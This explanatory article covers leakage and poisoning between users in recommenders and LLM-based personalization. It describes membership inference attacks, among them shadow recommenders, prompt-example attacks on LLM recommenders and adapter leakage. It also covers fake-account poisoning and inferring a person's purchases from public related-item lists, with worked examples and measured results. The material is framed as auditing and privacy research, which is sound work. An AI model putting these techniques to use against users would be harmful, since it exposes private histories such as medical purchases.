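# Leakage and poisoning between users in personalization systems that pool many people's data

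## How pooled personalization works and how users can affect one another

Pooled personalization uses data from other users to help personalize a service for one user. An online shop does this when it suggests books that similar customers bought. A language-model assistant does it when it draws on one person's text, ratings or notes to answer another. Most people give a service too little data to work from, so services fill the gaps with patterns from everyone else. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea from the recommenders of the early 1990s to present systems built on language models. Pooling also lets each user's data affect what other users receive, so private information can leak to other users and hostile data can distort their results.

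The oldest form is collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in many users' choices without needing any description of the items. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the table below, from an imaginary bookshop, a 1 marks a purchase.

| | Atlas | Baking | Chess | Diabetes | Essays | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
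| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | |
| Dev | | | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | | | | | 1 | 1 |

Ben is the only customer who owns *Diabetes*, a guide to living with the illness. The shop wants to recommend one more book to Ana.

### From the table to a recommendation

User-based filtering looks for customers whose rows resemble Ana's. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early version built for Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose readers scored articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers, the server computed the correlation, from −1 to 1, between their scores on articles both had rated. It then predicted a reader's missing score as an average of other readers' scores, weighted by these correlations. Readers who reliably disagreed with you were useful too, because their low scores raised your prediction.

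For purchases, a common measure of similarity is the number of items two customers have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their purchase counts. Ana owns three books, Ben owns four, and they have three in common, so their similarity is 3/√(3 × 4), or 0.87. Ana's similarity to Chloe is 0.67, to Dev 0.33 and to Eva 0. Suppose the shop uses Ana's two nearest neighbors and scores each book by adding up the similarities of the neighbors who own it. *Diabetes* gets 0.87 from Ben and *Essays* gets 0.67 from Chloe, so Ana sees *Diabetes* first.

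Deleting a single cell, Ben's purchase of *Diabetes*, changes Ana's first recommendation to *Essays*, even though her own row is unchanged. Ben is now even more similar to her, but he owns nothing that she lacks.

Item-to-item filtering compares columns instead of rows. Amazon adopted it in the 1990s, when, according to the IEEE Computer Society, the usual method was to look for people with similar purchases. With the same similarity formula applied to columns, *Diabetes* scores 0.58 against each of Ana's three books, for a total of 1.73. *Essays* scores 0.33 against each, for a total of 1.00, so *Diabetes* ranks first again. Every link between *Diabetes* and another book in this table still comes from Ben's purchases. If the shop lists what buyers of *Diabetes* also bought, it will show *Atlas*, *Baking* and *Chess*, which is the rest of Ben's purchase history. A real shop has more buyers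 per book, which makes one person's purchases harder to pick out, though much less so for obscure titles.

Matrix factorization replaces both comparisons with embeddings, lists of numbers that the model learns to represent each user and each item. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives 20 to 100 numbers as a typical length. To predict a user's preference for an item, the system takes the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. It learns the embeddings by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and recorded preferences, plus a penalty on large values that keeps it from fitting noise. One standard method goes through the recorded preferences one at a time and slightly adjusts the two embeddings involved to reduce the error on each. In purchase data,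 a blank may only mean that the customer never came across the book, so the system can treat it as "probably not interested" and give it less weight than a purchase.

A single training step shows how Ben's purchase can affect Ana's recommendations. Suppose that partway through training, the two-number embeddings are: Ana (1.0, 0.2), Ben (1.0, 0.0), *Diabetes* (0.4, 0.5), *Essays* (0.5, 0.5). Ana's predicted preference is 0.6 for *Essays* and 0.5 for *Diabetes*. The next training step uses Ben's purchase of *Diabetes*. The recorded value is 1 and the prediction is 0.4, so the error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.5 and the penalty switched off, the embedding of *Diabetes* moves by 0.5 × 0.6 × (1.0, 0.0), to (0.7, 0.5). Ana's predicted preference for *Diabetes* is now 0.8, higher than for *Essays*. Her prediction changed because the shop uses the same embedding of the book to score it for everyone.

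Very large systems use the same arithmetic. X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). In that code, the retrieval stage selects candidate posts by the dot product of a user embedding and a post embedding.

### Newer ways of pooling

In federated learning, devices keep their raw data and send model updates to a server that combines them. Ben's phone would send a change to the shared embeddings, computed from his purchase record, so he can still influence Ana even though the record never leaves his phone.

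Language models have added other ways for one user's data to affect another user's results. Some systems retrieve text from similar users and put it into the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (2025) trains user embeddings to find those users, and *ClusterRAG* (2026) sorts users into clusters first, because comparing every pair among millions takes a lot of computation. An assistant with shared memory stores notes from one person's conversations and can use them in another's. Tuning on user feedback changes a shared model for everyone based on some users' ratings of its answers.

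Systems can also share adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a large language model. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each user and measured how much the adapters had in common. Thirty-two directions learned from one group of users captured between 54% and 68% of the adapter changes of other users, measured by squared size, while random directions captured 0.78%. Their system, LINEUP, therefore learns a bank of adapter pieces across many users and fits only eight numbers for each new user, compared with 4.19 million in their private-adapter baseline. The people whose data trained the bank affect every later user, but later users don't affect anyone else, at least until the operator retrains the bank with their data.

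### Three harms and five positions

Membership inference means working out whether a system used a given person's data, or one record of it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inferring whether a user's history was used in training and inferring whether one particular interaction was. For Ben, the first concerns his row and the second his *Diabetes* cell. His presence in a bookshop's data reveals little, but the cell points to an illness. For language models, the paper adds a further target, which is whether someone's private information is in the prompt, rather than the training data, when the model answers.

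Cross-user exposure means one user learning another user's history or traits from what the system shows. Unlike membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the system's data includes it, exposure reveals information the attacker did not have. The attacker usually needs some auxiliary information, meaning prior knowledge about the target. If Ben has publicly reviewed *Atlas*, *Baking* and *Chess*, and Ana knows that few people read all three, she can learn something about Ben when *Diabetes* appears at the top of her list. In *You Might Also Like*, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues list sources of such knowledge: public ratings on the site itself, playlists that people embed in their blogs, and favorite books on a social-media profile. They judged that needing this information was not much of an obstacle because it was so easy to get.

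Poisoning means supplying data or feedback chosen to change what a shared system learns and gives to others. Before any attack, Chloe's two nearest neighbors are Ana and Ben, and her first recommendation is *Chess*. Someone who wants to sell *Fishing* opens one fake account and gives it *Atlas*, *Baking*, *Essays* and *Fishing*. Its similarity to Chloe is 0.87, higher than anyone else's, so it replaces Ben as one of her two nearest neighbors, and *Fishing* becomes her first recommendation. Resnick and colleagues argued in 1994 that readers have a reason to rate honestly, because dishonest ratings make their own later predictions worse. That reason doesn't apply to an account that exists only to send ratings.

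What an attacker can do depends on where the attacker stands.

| Position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | Public outputs, such as related-item lists, and how they move over time | Nothing |
| Ordinary user | The same, plus the recommendations to one account | One row |
| Holder of many fake accounts | The recommendations to every one of those accounts | Many rows, each built to resemble a chosen target |
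| Participant in federated training | The shared model, round after round | The updates that the participant's device sends |
| Operator | The whole table or, in federated training, whatever reaches the server | The data, the model and what each user receives |

Anyone who claims that a system is safe has to specify the attacker's position. For example, a site that hides its related-item lists is protected against an outside observer but not against someone using fake accounts.

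### Running the system with and without one user

All three harms come down to one person's data making a difference to what others receive, and an auditor can measure that difference directly. Train the system on all the data and save every user's recommendations. Remove one user, train again with the same settings, and compare the lists of everyone who remains. Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher (2019), in *Power of the Few*, put this into a formula:

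influence(u) = the sum, over every other user v, of the Jaccard distance between v's list with u in the data and v's list without u

The Jaccard distance between two lists is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct items that appear in both. It is 0 for lists with the same items and 1 for lists with none in common. An older measure averaged the shift in predicted ratings over all items. Eskandanian and colleagues dropped it because most of those items never reach anyone's list, so users would not notice the shift.

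In the bookshop, with lists one book long and user-based neighbors, removing Ben changes only Ana's recommendation, so his influence is 1 out of a possible 4. Removing Eva changes nothing, so her influence is 0. Eskandanian and colleagues found the same unevenness in film ratings, book ratings and job recommendations, where a few users had a large influence and most had little. Influence also depended on the algorithm's settings. In the film data, longer embeddings gave a small number of users more influence, but in the book data they gave them less. An auditor therefore has to test the configuration that will actually run and look at the most influential users as well as the average.

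The comparison can also show whether the influence helps or hurts. In *Removing Bad Influence*, Meister, Wegmeth and colleagues removed each user in turn from five datasets and recorded how the quality of every other user's recommendations changed under three algorithms. They then left out the users who most harmed others. With item-to-item filtering, dropping 3.56% of users improved recommendations by 3% on average, but the matrix-factorization method they tried got slightly worse. These were users in ordinary research datasets, so a bad effect on other people is weak evidence that an account is hostile. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs one retraining per user. Meister and colleagues point to a less demanding substitute from 2005, in which Rashid and colleagues estimated influence from simple features of a user's ratings. Those estimates closely matched the measured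 values, with a squared correlation of 0.94 for user-based filtering and 0.99 for item-based.

Neural recommenders make the result harder to interpret, because almost any change to their training data changes almost everything they output. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) deleted one random interaction of one user and retrained four models that predict a user's next choice. They compared the full rankings before and after with a score that is 1 for identical lists and about 0.5 for two randomly shuffled ones. Most results fell between 0.75 and 0.95, and some dropped below 0.6, though accuracy barely changed. The rankings shift partly because a small change in one training step alters every step after it, and partly because training rewards the model only for putting the right item first, which leaves the order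 of the other items loosely constrained. Deleting an early interaction has a larger effect because it alters more of the later steps. For one model, the score was 0.86 after deleting a random user's first interaction and 0.96 after deleting a random user's last.

So a changed list does not by itself mean a leak. Ana's new recommendation exposes Ben because it contains his book, whereas a reshuffle of the lower ranks may reveal nothing about him. Two training runs on identical data can also differ because they started from different random numbers. Oh and colleagues fixed those numbers so that only the data could explain the difference, which is the right design for finding out whether one user's data had an effect. But an attacker sees a single run and does not know its random numbers. To learn what the attacker could detect, the auditor has to train with and without Ben's data from many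 random starts and check whether the lists with Ben can be distinguished from the lists without him.

The comparison also separates influence from general patterns. Suppose a neighbor knows that Ben bought *Atlas* and guesses that he bought *Baking*. The guess is right, and the shop's lists support it, since everyone who owns one book owns the other. But Ana and Chloe would still show this pattern without Ben's data, so deleting his row would not have prevented the neighbor from learning this about him from other people's purchases. The link between *Diabetes* and the other three books, however, disappears when Ben's data is removed. Membership tests face the same difficulty, according to He and colleagues, because two people with similar tastes can get similar recommendations when only one of them is in the training data, and popular items are recommended to everybody.

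Calandrino and colleagues compared two ways of inferring simulated users' secret answers on Hunch, a site that gave recommendations based on personal questions. A predictor that relied on general correlations between answers got 33.75% right. Their own method, which used changes in the site's public statistics after a user answered, got 73.75% right. The second method cannot work on someone who is absent from the data, however many similar people are present. Joint differential privacy limits this kind of influence by guaranteeing that any one user's data only slightly affects what all other users receive. It does not prevent inferences from general patterns.

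In a purely content-based system, users don't influence one another's recommendations. The system scores books for Ana from their descriptions and her own purchases, so her list is the same whether or not Ben is a customer. Calandrino and colleagues excluded such systems from their attacks for this reason. Pandora's internet radio used descriptions from trained analysts, who scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Users can affect one another again if the shop ranks by popularity, trains its scoring on customers' clicks, or accepts reader-written tags as descriptions. Koren and colleagues rate collaborative filtering, which pools users' data, as generally more accurate than content-based methods, except for new users and new items. Descriptions also take work to collect.

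Wang and colleagues propose another way to fill in a thin profile, with more data from the same person. Fifteen participants gave their exported Amazon history to a language-model agent running on their own machines and asked it to rank products they might buy in the next three months. The top five included at least one product they actually bought 86.6% of the time, and 90.0% of the time when the agent also had their Google and YouTube history. Neither version used other customers' purchase records, so the experiment does not show how such an agent would compare with a recommender that pools them.

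## Testing whether a person's data was used

An auditor who can retrain the shop's system with and without Ben's data can see what that data changed. An attacker has only the system the shop runs, and must guess from its behavior whether it used Ben's data. A membership inference test measures how accurate such guesses are. To run one, the auditor decides what the attacker wants to learn and what the attacker can see, sorts people into members (whose data the system used) and non-members, scores each person, and counts the right and wrong guesses.

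### Setting up the test

A test can target Ben's whole row, his purchase of *Diabetes* alone or, in a recommender built on a language model, a record in the prompt. For language-model systems, the survey by He and colleagues proposes tracking separately whether a record contributed to training, to stored memory and to the current prompt. This matters for deletion because removing Ben's purchase from the training data does not remove a stored summary that describes him as diabetic.

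A test on single interactions has to measure whether an attacker can tell that an interaction was in the training data, rather than whether it happened. If the shop kept a tenth of all purchases out of training, an attacker could correctly guess that Ben bought *Baking* but be wrong that the purchase was used in training.

Next, the auditor decides what the attacker can see. Outsiders usually see a ranked list of items, while a developer also sees the scores behind it. Most attacks on lists assume that the attacker knows Ben's history and can see the list recommended to him. An ordinary user can't see this much, so the attacker would need access to Ben's account or an interface that returns recommendations for any history submitted to it. Ben himself has everything the attack requires, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*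 that users could run it to check whether a service has used their data.

The members and non-members should differ only in membership. The safest way to get such groups is to split people at random before training and train on one half. If the groups differ in anything else, the attacker can exploit that difference, and the test result may suggest a leak that doesn't exist.

The attack then gives each person a score, and the attacker calls everyone above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members whom the attacker correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly calls members. Two common summaries are:

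- AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.
- Advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Guessing gives 0.

AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false positives for any attacker to use. He et al. therefore recommend also reporting the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, provided that the test is large enough. Many tests are too small. With 100 non-members, one false positive gives a measured rate of 1%, and an attack whose real false-positive rate is 3% would produce no false positives in about one test in twenty.

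### Attacks that use recommendation lists

Zhang and colleagues assume that a system trained on Ben's history will recommend items similar to those in it. The attacker can't use the real shop to work out how similar the items must be to suggest that Ben's data was used, because the attacker doesn't know whose data the shop used. The attacker therefore builds an imitation, called a shadow recommender, and works it out from that.

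1. Factorize a table of ratings, as in matrix factorization, and keep the item embeddings.
2. Split a second dataset into members and non-members. Train the shadow recommender on the members and collect recommendations for both groups.
3. For each person, average the embeddings of the items in their history, average the embeddings of the items recommended to them, and subtract one average from the other.
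4. Train a small neural network to tell members from non-members by this difference.
5. Compute the same difference for Ben in the real shop and give it to the network.

When the shadow recommender used the same algorithm as the target and similar data, the attack was close to perfect in several cases. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, it reached an AUC of 0.998 against both item-to-item filtering and neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the dot product of two embeddings with a neural network. The attack could fail if the attacker guessed the wrong algorithm. On Amazon's digital music data, a neural shadow gave an AUC of 0.987 against a neural target but 0.513, barely better than guessing, against item-to-item filtering. In one MovieLens test, cutting the list from 100 recommendations to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764.

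Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, do without the imitation. The attacker opens an empty account and records what the system recommends to it, which will normally be the most popular items. The attacker then averages the item embeddings of three lists (the popular items, Ben's history and Ben's recommendations) and computes two distances:

- α₁, from Ben's recommendations to the popular items
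- α₂, from Ben's recommendations to his own history

If α₁ is larger than α₂, the recommendations are closer to Ben's history than to the popular items, and the attacker calls him a member. For example, if the averages are (0.2, 0.8) for the popular items, (0.9, 0.3) for Ben's history and (0.7, 0.4) for his recommendations, then α₁ is 0.64 and α₂ is 0.22, so Ben is classed as a member. The attacker doesn't have to tune a threshold. The attack requires some ratings data to make the item embeddings, but not the shop's own data or any knowledge of its algorithm. It took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' method.

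Chi and colleagues tried this on five recommenders and three datasets: MovieLens-1M, Amazon beauty products, and Ta-feng, which contains purchase records from a Taiwanese supermarket chain. BERT4Rec, Caser and GRU4Rec are neural networks that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Each cell shows accuracy, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, in percent.

| Recommender | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Beauty | Ta-feng |
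|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item filtering | 79.3 / 61.1 / 2.5 | 81.5 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 98.1 / 96.1 / 0.0 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 96.8 / 96.0 / 2.5 | 62.0 / 24.1 / 0.0 | 85.6 / 71.3 / 0.0 |
| BERT4Rec | 80.8 / 67.5 / 5.9 | 69.3 / 38.6 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 21.0 / 0.0 |
| Caser | 98.6 / 99.7 / 2.5 | 72.7 / 45.3 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 95.4 / 0.0 |
| GRU4Rec | 98.3 / 99.9 / 3.3 | 92.3 / 84.5 / 0.0 | 99.1 / 98.3 / 0.0 |

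Accuracy alone would be misleading here. For BERT4Rec on Ta-feng, accuracy was only 64.5%, but the attacker identified a fifth of the members with no false alarms. An attack that misclassified about 35% of both members and non-members would have about the same accuracy, but the attacker would learn much less about any one person.

These accuracies also assume equal numbers of members and non-members, which an attacker will rarely face. For example, an attacker might test 10,000 people in the case of item-to-item filtering on MovieLens-1M, where the attack has a true-positive rate of 61.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

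| Members among the 10,000 | Members found | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,055 | 125 | 96% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 611 | 225 | 73% |
| 100 (1%) | 61 | 248 | 20% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | 250 | 2% |

The attack has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every row, so a positive result always multiplies the odds of membership by 61.1/2.5, or about 24. If 1% of the candidates are members, a positive result raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:4. For 90% of positive results to be correct at that base rate, the attacker would need a false-positive rate below 0.07% with the same true-positive rate, which is why results at very low false-positive rates matter. The base rate depends on how the attacker picks candidates. It may be tiny for names drawn at random from a phone book, but it is probably high for people who have posted reviews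 on the shop's own site.

### Training or personalization?

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Chi and colleagues have a serious problem in how they treat non-members. Members received personalized recommendations and non-members received the most popular items, on the grounds that a system can't personalize for someone whose history it has never seen. This is true of a customer who signed up a minute ago, but a system can also leave a person out of training and still read that person's history when it makes a recommendation. GRU4Rec, for example, can take a new person's sequence of purchases and predict the next one. If Ben opts out of training but lets the shop use his history for his own recommendations, his list will resemble his history and the attacker will wrongly call him a member.

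Several of the results suggest that the attacks may detect whether the system personalizes for someone, rather than whether it trained on their data.

The zeros in the table are one. If a non-member and the empty account receive the same list, α₁ is zero, and the attacker can never call that person a member. This probably explains why the false-positive rate is exactly zero in all ten tests on Amazon Beauty and Ta-feng. (On MovieLens some of the non-members' lists must have differed from the empty account's.)

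Zhang and colleagues' own defense is stronger evidence, because it changed only what non-members saw, by recommending a random tenth of a larger set of popular items. The trained model and the members' lists stayed the same, so the defense should have made little difference if the attack mainly detected traces of training. But the attack's AUC against neural collaborative filtering on the music data fell from 0.987 to 0.576, and its AUC against matrix factorization fell to between 0.500 and 0.513 on all three datasets. The attack still reached 0.812 against item-to-item filtering on the music data, perhaps because a random handful of popular items remains easy to tell from a personalized list.

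They also attacked a content-based recommender, with an AUC of 0.986. The attack worked about as well as it had on collaborative filtering, even though a content-based recommender doesn't need to pool people's data.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on new users getting popular items, and He and colleagues call this assumption "brittle". I would go further and say that an auditor can't use these figures to establish that a shared model remembers its training data. The figures do show that a list of recommendations can reveal that a service holds someone's history, which is harmful if the service recommends medical treatments, for example. But anyone who can see Ben's personalized list on such a service hardly needs a statistical test to learn that he uses it.

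A counterfactual design, which compares training with and without Ben, would separate the two explanations if the system treats everyone alike at recommendation time. To cover many users at once, the auditor trains several models, each on a random half of the users, then gives every model Ben's history and collects its recommendations for him. His tastes and the books' popularity are the same throughout, so a consistent difference between models trained with and without him must come from training. Matrix factorization has no embedding for a person it never trained on, so the auditor must compute one from that person's history while holding the item embeddings fixed. To test a single interaction, the auditor keeps the rest of Ben's row and includes *Diabetes* in only half of the training runs.

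RecLiRA, one of the methods in He and colleagues' survey, comes closer to this design. It trains shadow models with and without a record and fits a bell curve to the confidence that each group of models gives the record. The tester then checks which curve better fits the real system's confidence in the record. The test needs confidence scores, so it suits a developer more than an outsider. The developer can also give each record a privacy score, which is the natural logarithm of the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Rates of 61.1% and 2.5% would give a score of 3.2, and guessing would give 0. In the experiments that the survey describes, removing high-risk users raised the scores of some of the people who remained, so a developer who deletes the riskiest records has to run the test again afterwards.

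Even so, He and colleagues still list counterfactual tests that control for taste and popularity as work for the future.

### Records in a language model's prompt

Some recommenders include a few other customers' histories and recommendations in a language model's prompt as examples of the task. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can tell if a particular customer is one of these examples. The attacker knows that customer's history and earlier recommendations, but sees only the model's answers.

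In the first attack, ItemMem, the attacker sends an ordinary request containing Ben's history and counts how many of the ten recommended items match his earlier recommendations. A model with Ben's example in its prompt tends to repeat it. For the largest model tested, on film data, the best cutoff for deciding that his example was in the prompt lay between 6 and 10 matches. In the other attack, RecInertia, the attacker replaces part of Ben's history with very different items and asks again. If the recommendations barely change, the model is probably following the example in its prompt instead of the altered history. Replacing more items made this attack weaker, possibly because the model then relied more on the new history.

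The groups in this experiment are much better matched. In each of 100 trials, He, Fang and colleagues drew the examples at random from one set of users and took a non-member from another. They then attacked a member and the non-member using the same kind of request, so the model personalized for both. Both attacks worked well on most combinations of model and dataset, and the newer models, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS, seemed more vulnerable than the older ones. An adapted version of the older similarity attack, which compares recommendations with the user's history, failed because members and non-members had nearly the same scores. This would be expected if the similarity attack had been detecting personalization all along, but the change from learned item embeddings to general text embeddings may also have weakened it.

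He, Fang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized these public datasets during their original training. They gave each model all but the last item in a user's history and asked for the last one. The models produced the correct item for at most 0.22% of MovieLens users and for none in the Amazon data, so the signal more likely came from the prompt.

The base rate depends heavily on how the service picks the examples it puts in the prompt. The prompts in these tests had between one and ten examples. If a shop with a million customers chose ten at random, a positive result about Ben would almost certainly be a false alarm. But many systems pick customers who resemble the person asking, so an attacker who submits Ben's own history might well get the system to fetch Ben's record.

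The usual protections against prompt theft helped only partly. An instruction not to reveal the prompt stopped the attack that simply asks the model whether it has seen a user with a given history. It was less effective against ItemMem, whose requests look like ordinary ones. Another defense used a second model to check each answer for similarity to the examples and trigger a new answer if it found any. This helped on the beauty data and in some other cases, but not reliably.

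### Fine-tuned language models and adapters

Fine-tuning puts users' data into the weights of a language model. Testing for that data by training shadow copies takes a lot of computation when the model is large. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems*, avoid this by distillation, training another model to imitate the target. They train the imitation differently on member and non-member examples, then give signals such as its confidence and loss to a classifier that decides whether an interaction was in the training data.

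A simpler method works when the attacker has access to the model from before fine-tuning. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, ask whether a person contributed anything at all to the fine-tuning data. The attacker has some text by that person, but not necessarily any of the text used in training. The score is

T = (1/m) Σ log [ p_tuned(xᵢ) / p_base(xᵢ) ]

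where x₁ to xₘ are the attacker's samples and p is the probability that each model assigns to a sample. Dividing by the base model's probability corrects for text that any model would find easy to predict. If fine-tuning made Ben's other emails more probable, it probably included emails by Ben. The attacker needs these probabilities, which many public services don't provide.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, on one group of users and tested whether an attacker could tell them from a held-out group. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for Enron emails, 0.66 for news articles (counting each website as a user) and 0.56 for Reddit comments. On the Enron emails, the attacker found only 4.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 27.9% at a rate of 5%. The dataset had just 136 senders, and the published percentages fit whole numbers of people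 out of 68, so these would be three and 19 people. A test this small gives little evidence of how well the attack works at the low false-positive rates that matter most.

Their mathematical analysis suggests who is most exposed. Let α be Ben's share of the fine-tuning data, D his distribution of text and D′ everybody else's. If the tuned model learns the whole mixture perfectly and the reference model learns everyone's text except Ben's, then his average score lies between two bounds:

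log α + KL(D ‖ D′) < average T ≤ α χ²(D ‖ D′)

KL and χ² measure how far Ben's writing differs from other people's. He is easier to detect if he contributed a large share of the data or has a distinctive style. If neither is true, the upper bound is close to zero. In experiments, adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65, so an email signature or a pet phrase could make someone easier to detect.

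Limiting each person's contribution was the most effective simple remedy. For artificial news users whose documents contained a repeated phrase, the attack's AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents each to almost chance with five, though such a limit is practical only for a service with many users. Removing duplicates lowered the AUC on news from 0.66 to 0.59. Stopping training early helped little, because on the news data the attack had reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the fine-tuning. Noise designed to protect individual emails lowered the Enron AUC to between 0.65 and 0.68 but did not reduce detection at the 1% false-positive rate.

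Adapters change few weights, and some earlier work concluded that they reveal little about their training data. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, dispute this. An adapter is useless without its base model, so anyone who downloads a published adapter normally has both and can compare them. Ran and colleagues ran fifteen attacks on adapters, several of which score a text under the base model and under the adapted model and take the difference. The best of them reached these AUCs on adapters for Llama 2:

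| Training data | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

The 512 members and 512 non-members were drawn at random from the same dataset. Earlier studies of language models' original training data had often used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. A classifier could then separate the groups by their content without using the model, and the attacks tested in those studies did little better than chance on fairly matched groups.

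The main results come from three passes through the training data, which is about when the models performed best on new text. After ten passes the best AUC approached 1.0, so overtraining an adapter reduces both quality and privacy. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, reduced the best AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95% and left performance fairly stable. Leaving certain layers out of the adapter also helped, but slightly reduced quality.

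These tests concern single texts, and the attacker has the full weights of both models. Ran and colleagues measured success by AUC, not by the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. Their results therefore show that adapters leak, but not how confidently an attacker could identify a particular record as one that was used.

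## Testing whether one user's history can be inferred from what others see

To test for cross-user exposure rather than membership, the auditor plays an attacker who knows part of Ben's history and tries to learn more of it from what the shop shows other people. Calandrino and colleagues published the first measured attacks of this kind in 2011. In their main method, the attacker doesn't need an account on the site and tracks changes in public related-items lists, such as "customers who bought this item also bought".

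### How a changing list reveals a purchase

Suppose that Ben has also bought *Gardening*, which nobody else owns, and has publicly reviewed it along with *Atlas*, *Baking* and *Chess*. Neither he nor anyone else has bought *Diabetes* yet. An attacker saves the related-items lists for the four reviewed books every day. Then Ben buys *Diabetes*. With lists three books long, the item similarity formula from before, and ties in alphabetical order, the lists change like this:

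| List for | Before | After | Movement of *Diabetes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas* | Baking, Chess, Gardening | Baking, Chess, Diabetes | Enters at 3 |
| *Baking* | Atlas, Chess, Gardening | Atlas, Chess, Diabetes | Enters at 3 |
| *Chess* | Atlas, Baking, Gardening | Atlas, Baking, Diabetes | Enters at 3 |
| *Gardening* | Atlas, Baking, Chess | Diabetes, Atlas, Baking | Enters at 1 |

The attack has five steps:

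1. Collect the known items, meaning those that the attacker already knows the target has.
2. Save the public list of each known item at regular intervals.
3. Compare two snapshots and put the changes in a matrix, with a row for each candidate item and a column for each known item. Each cell holds the number of places the candidate rose.
4. Score each candidate. The simplest score is the number of lists in which it appeared or rose.
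5. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, conclude that the target acquired the candidate between the two snapshots.

*Diabetes* scores 4 and every other book scores 0. Ana also owns *Atlas*, *Baking* and *Chess*, so an attacker who knew only about those three would suspect her as much as Ben. The attacker can rule her out because she doesn't own *Gardening*.

Rare items leak more because fewer people own them, which narrows down who could have caused a change, and because a single purchase changes their similarities more. One more customer who owns both of two items raises their similarity by about 1/√(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of buyers. The increase is about 0.1 if each item has 10 buyers and 0.0001 if each has 10,000. Calandrino and colleagues therefore gave more weight to changes in the lists of obscure items. They also gave more weight to sets of known items from several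 genres. Mostly the same people watch two seasons of the same television series, so the second season adds little evidence.

Delayed updates make the attack harder. Hunch, the site that asked its members personal questions, published the covariance between every pair of answers, a measure of how often they go together. It seemed to refresh these figures in chunks, so one pair might change on Tuesday and another on Thursday. An attacker who compared two days would miss most of the effect. The attack therefore first looks for rises among the known answers themselves, which show that the site has processed them, and then computes

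score(t) = (processed known answers whose covariance with t rose) / (all processed known answers)

The attacker accepts candidate t only if both this fraction and its numerator are large enough. The method relies on many known answers being added to the published figures at the same time, as happened on Hunch.

### Results on live sites and stored ratings

Calandrino and colleagues report the attack's yield and accuracy. Yield is the number of inferences the attacker makes per user in an observation period, right or wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. Raising the threshold lowers the yield and usually raises the accuracy. The harm depends on both, because one correct inference can reveal an illness, and many uncertain ones can still hurt someone whose insurer acts on probabilities.

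| Test | What the attacker could see | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, 8 simulated users | Exact covariances | 30 answers each | 78% accuracy when inferring all 10 secret answers |
| LibraryThing, 3 users, four months | Related-book lists, updated daily | 200 books each | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm, 9 users, six months | Lists of up to 250 tracks, updated once | 500 most-played tracks each | For one user, 557 correct inferences at 21% accuracy, or 27 at 51% |
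| Amazon, 539 reviewers, one month | Top 10 related items, daily | About 120 reviewed items each | 787 inferences with at least five supporting lists; accuracy unknown |
| Netflix ratings, about 1,570 simulated targets, one month | Lists of 50 films with exact scores, daily | Half of each person's ratings | 7.5% of new ratings inferred at 80% accuracy, or 4.5% at 90% |

The attack on Hunch had the strongest results, but also the easiest conditions. The attacker sent the target links to chosen questions, and the target was supposed to answer them all at once. Five volunteers also took part, each with 15 known and 5 secret answers. In its most cautious setting, the attack inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without an error. That was at most about 27 answers, and zero errors in 27 is still compatible with a true error rate of around 10%.

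The three users of LibraryThing, a site for cataloging one's books, were unusually active, adding 30 to 40 books a month. If the yields cover all four months, the attacker correctly inferred about a fifth of the new books at the lower threshold and about 4% at the higher one. Many false positives came from public libraries with accounts on the site. A library that owned all of the target's known books could add a new one and cause the same changes as if the target had added it.

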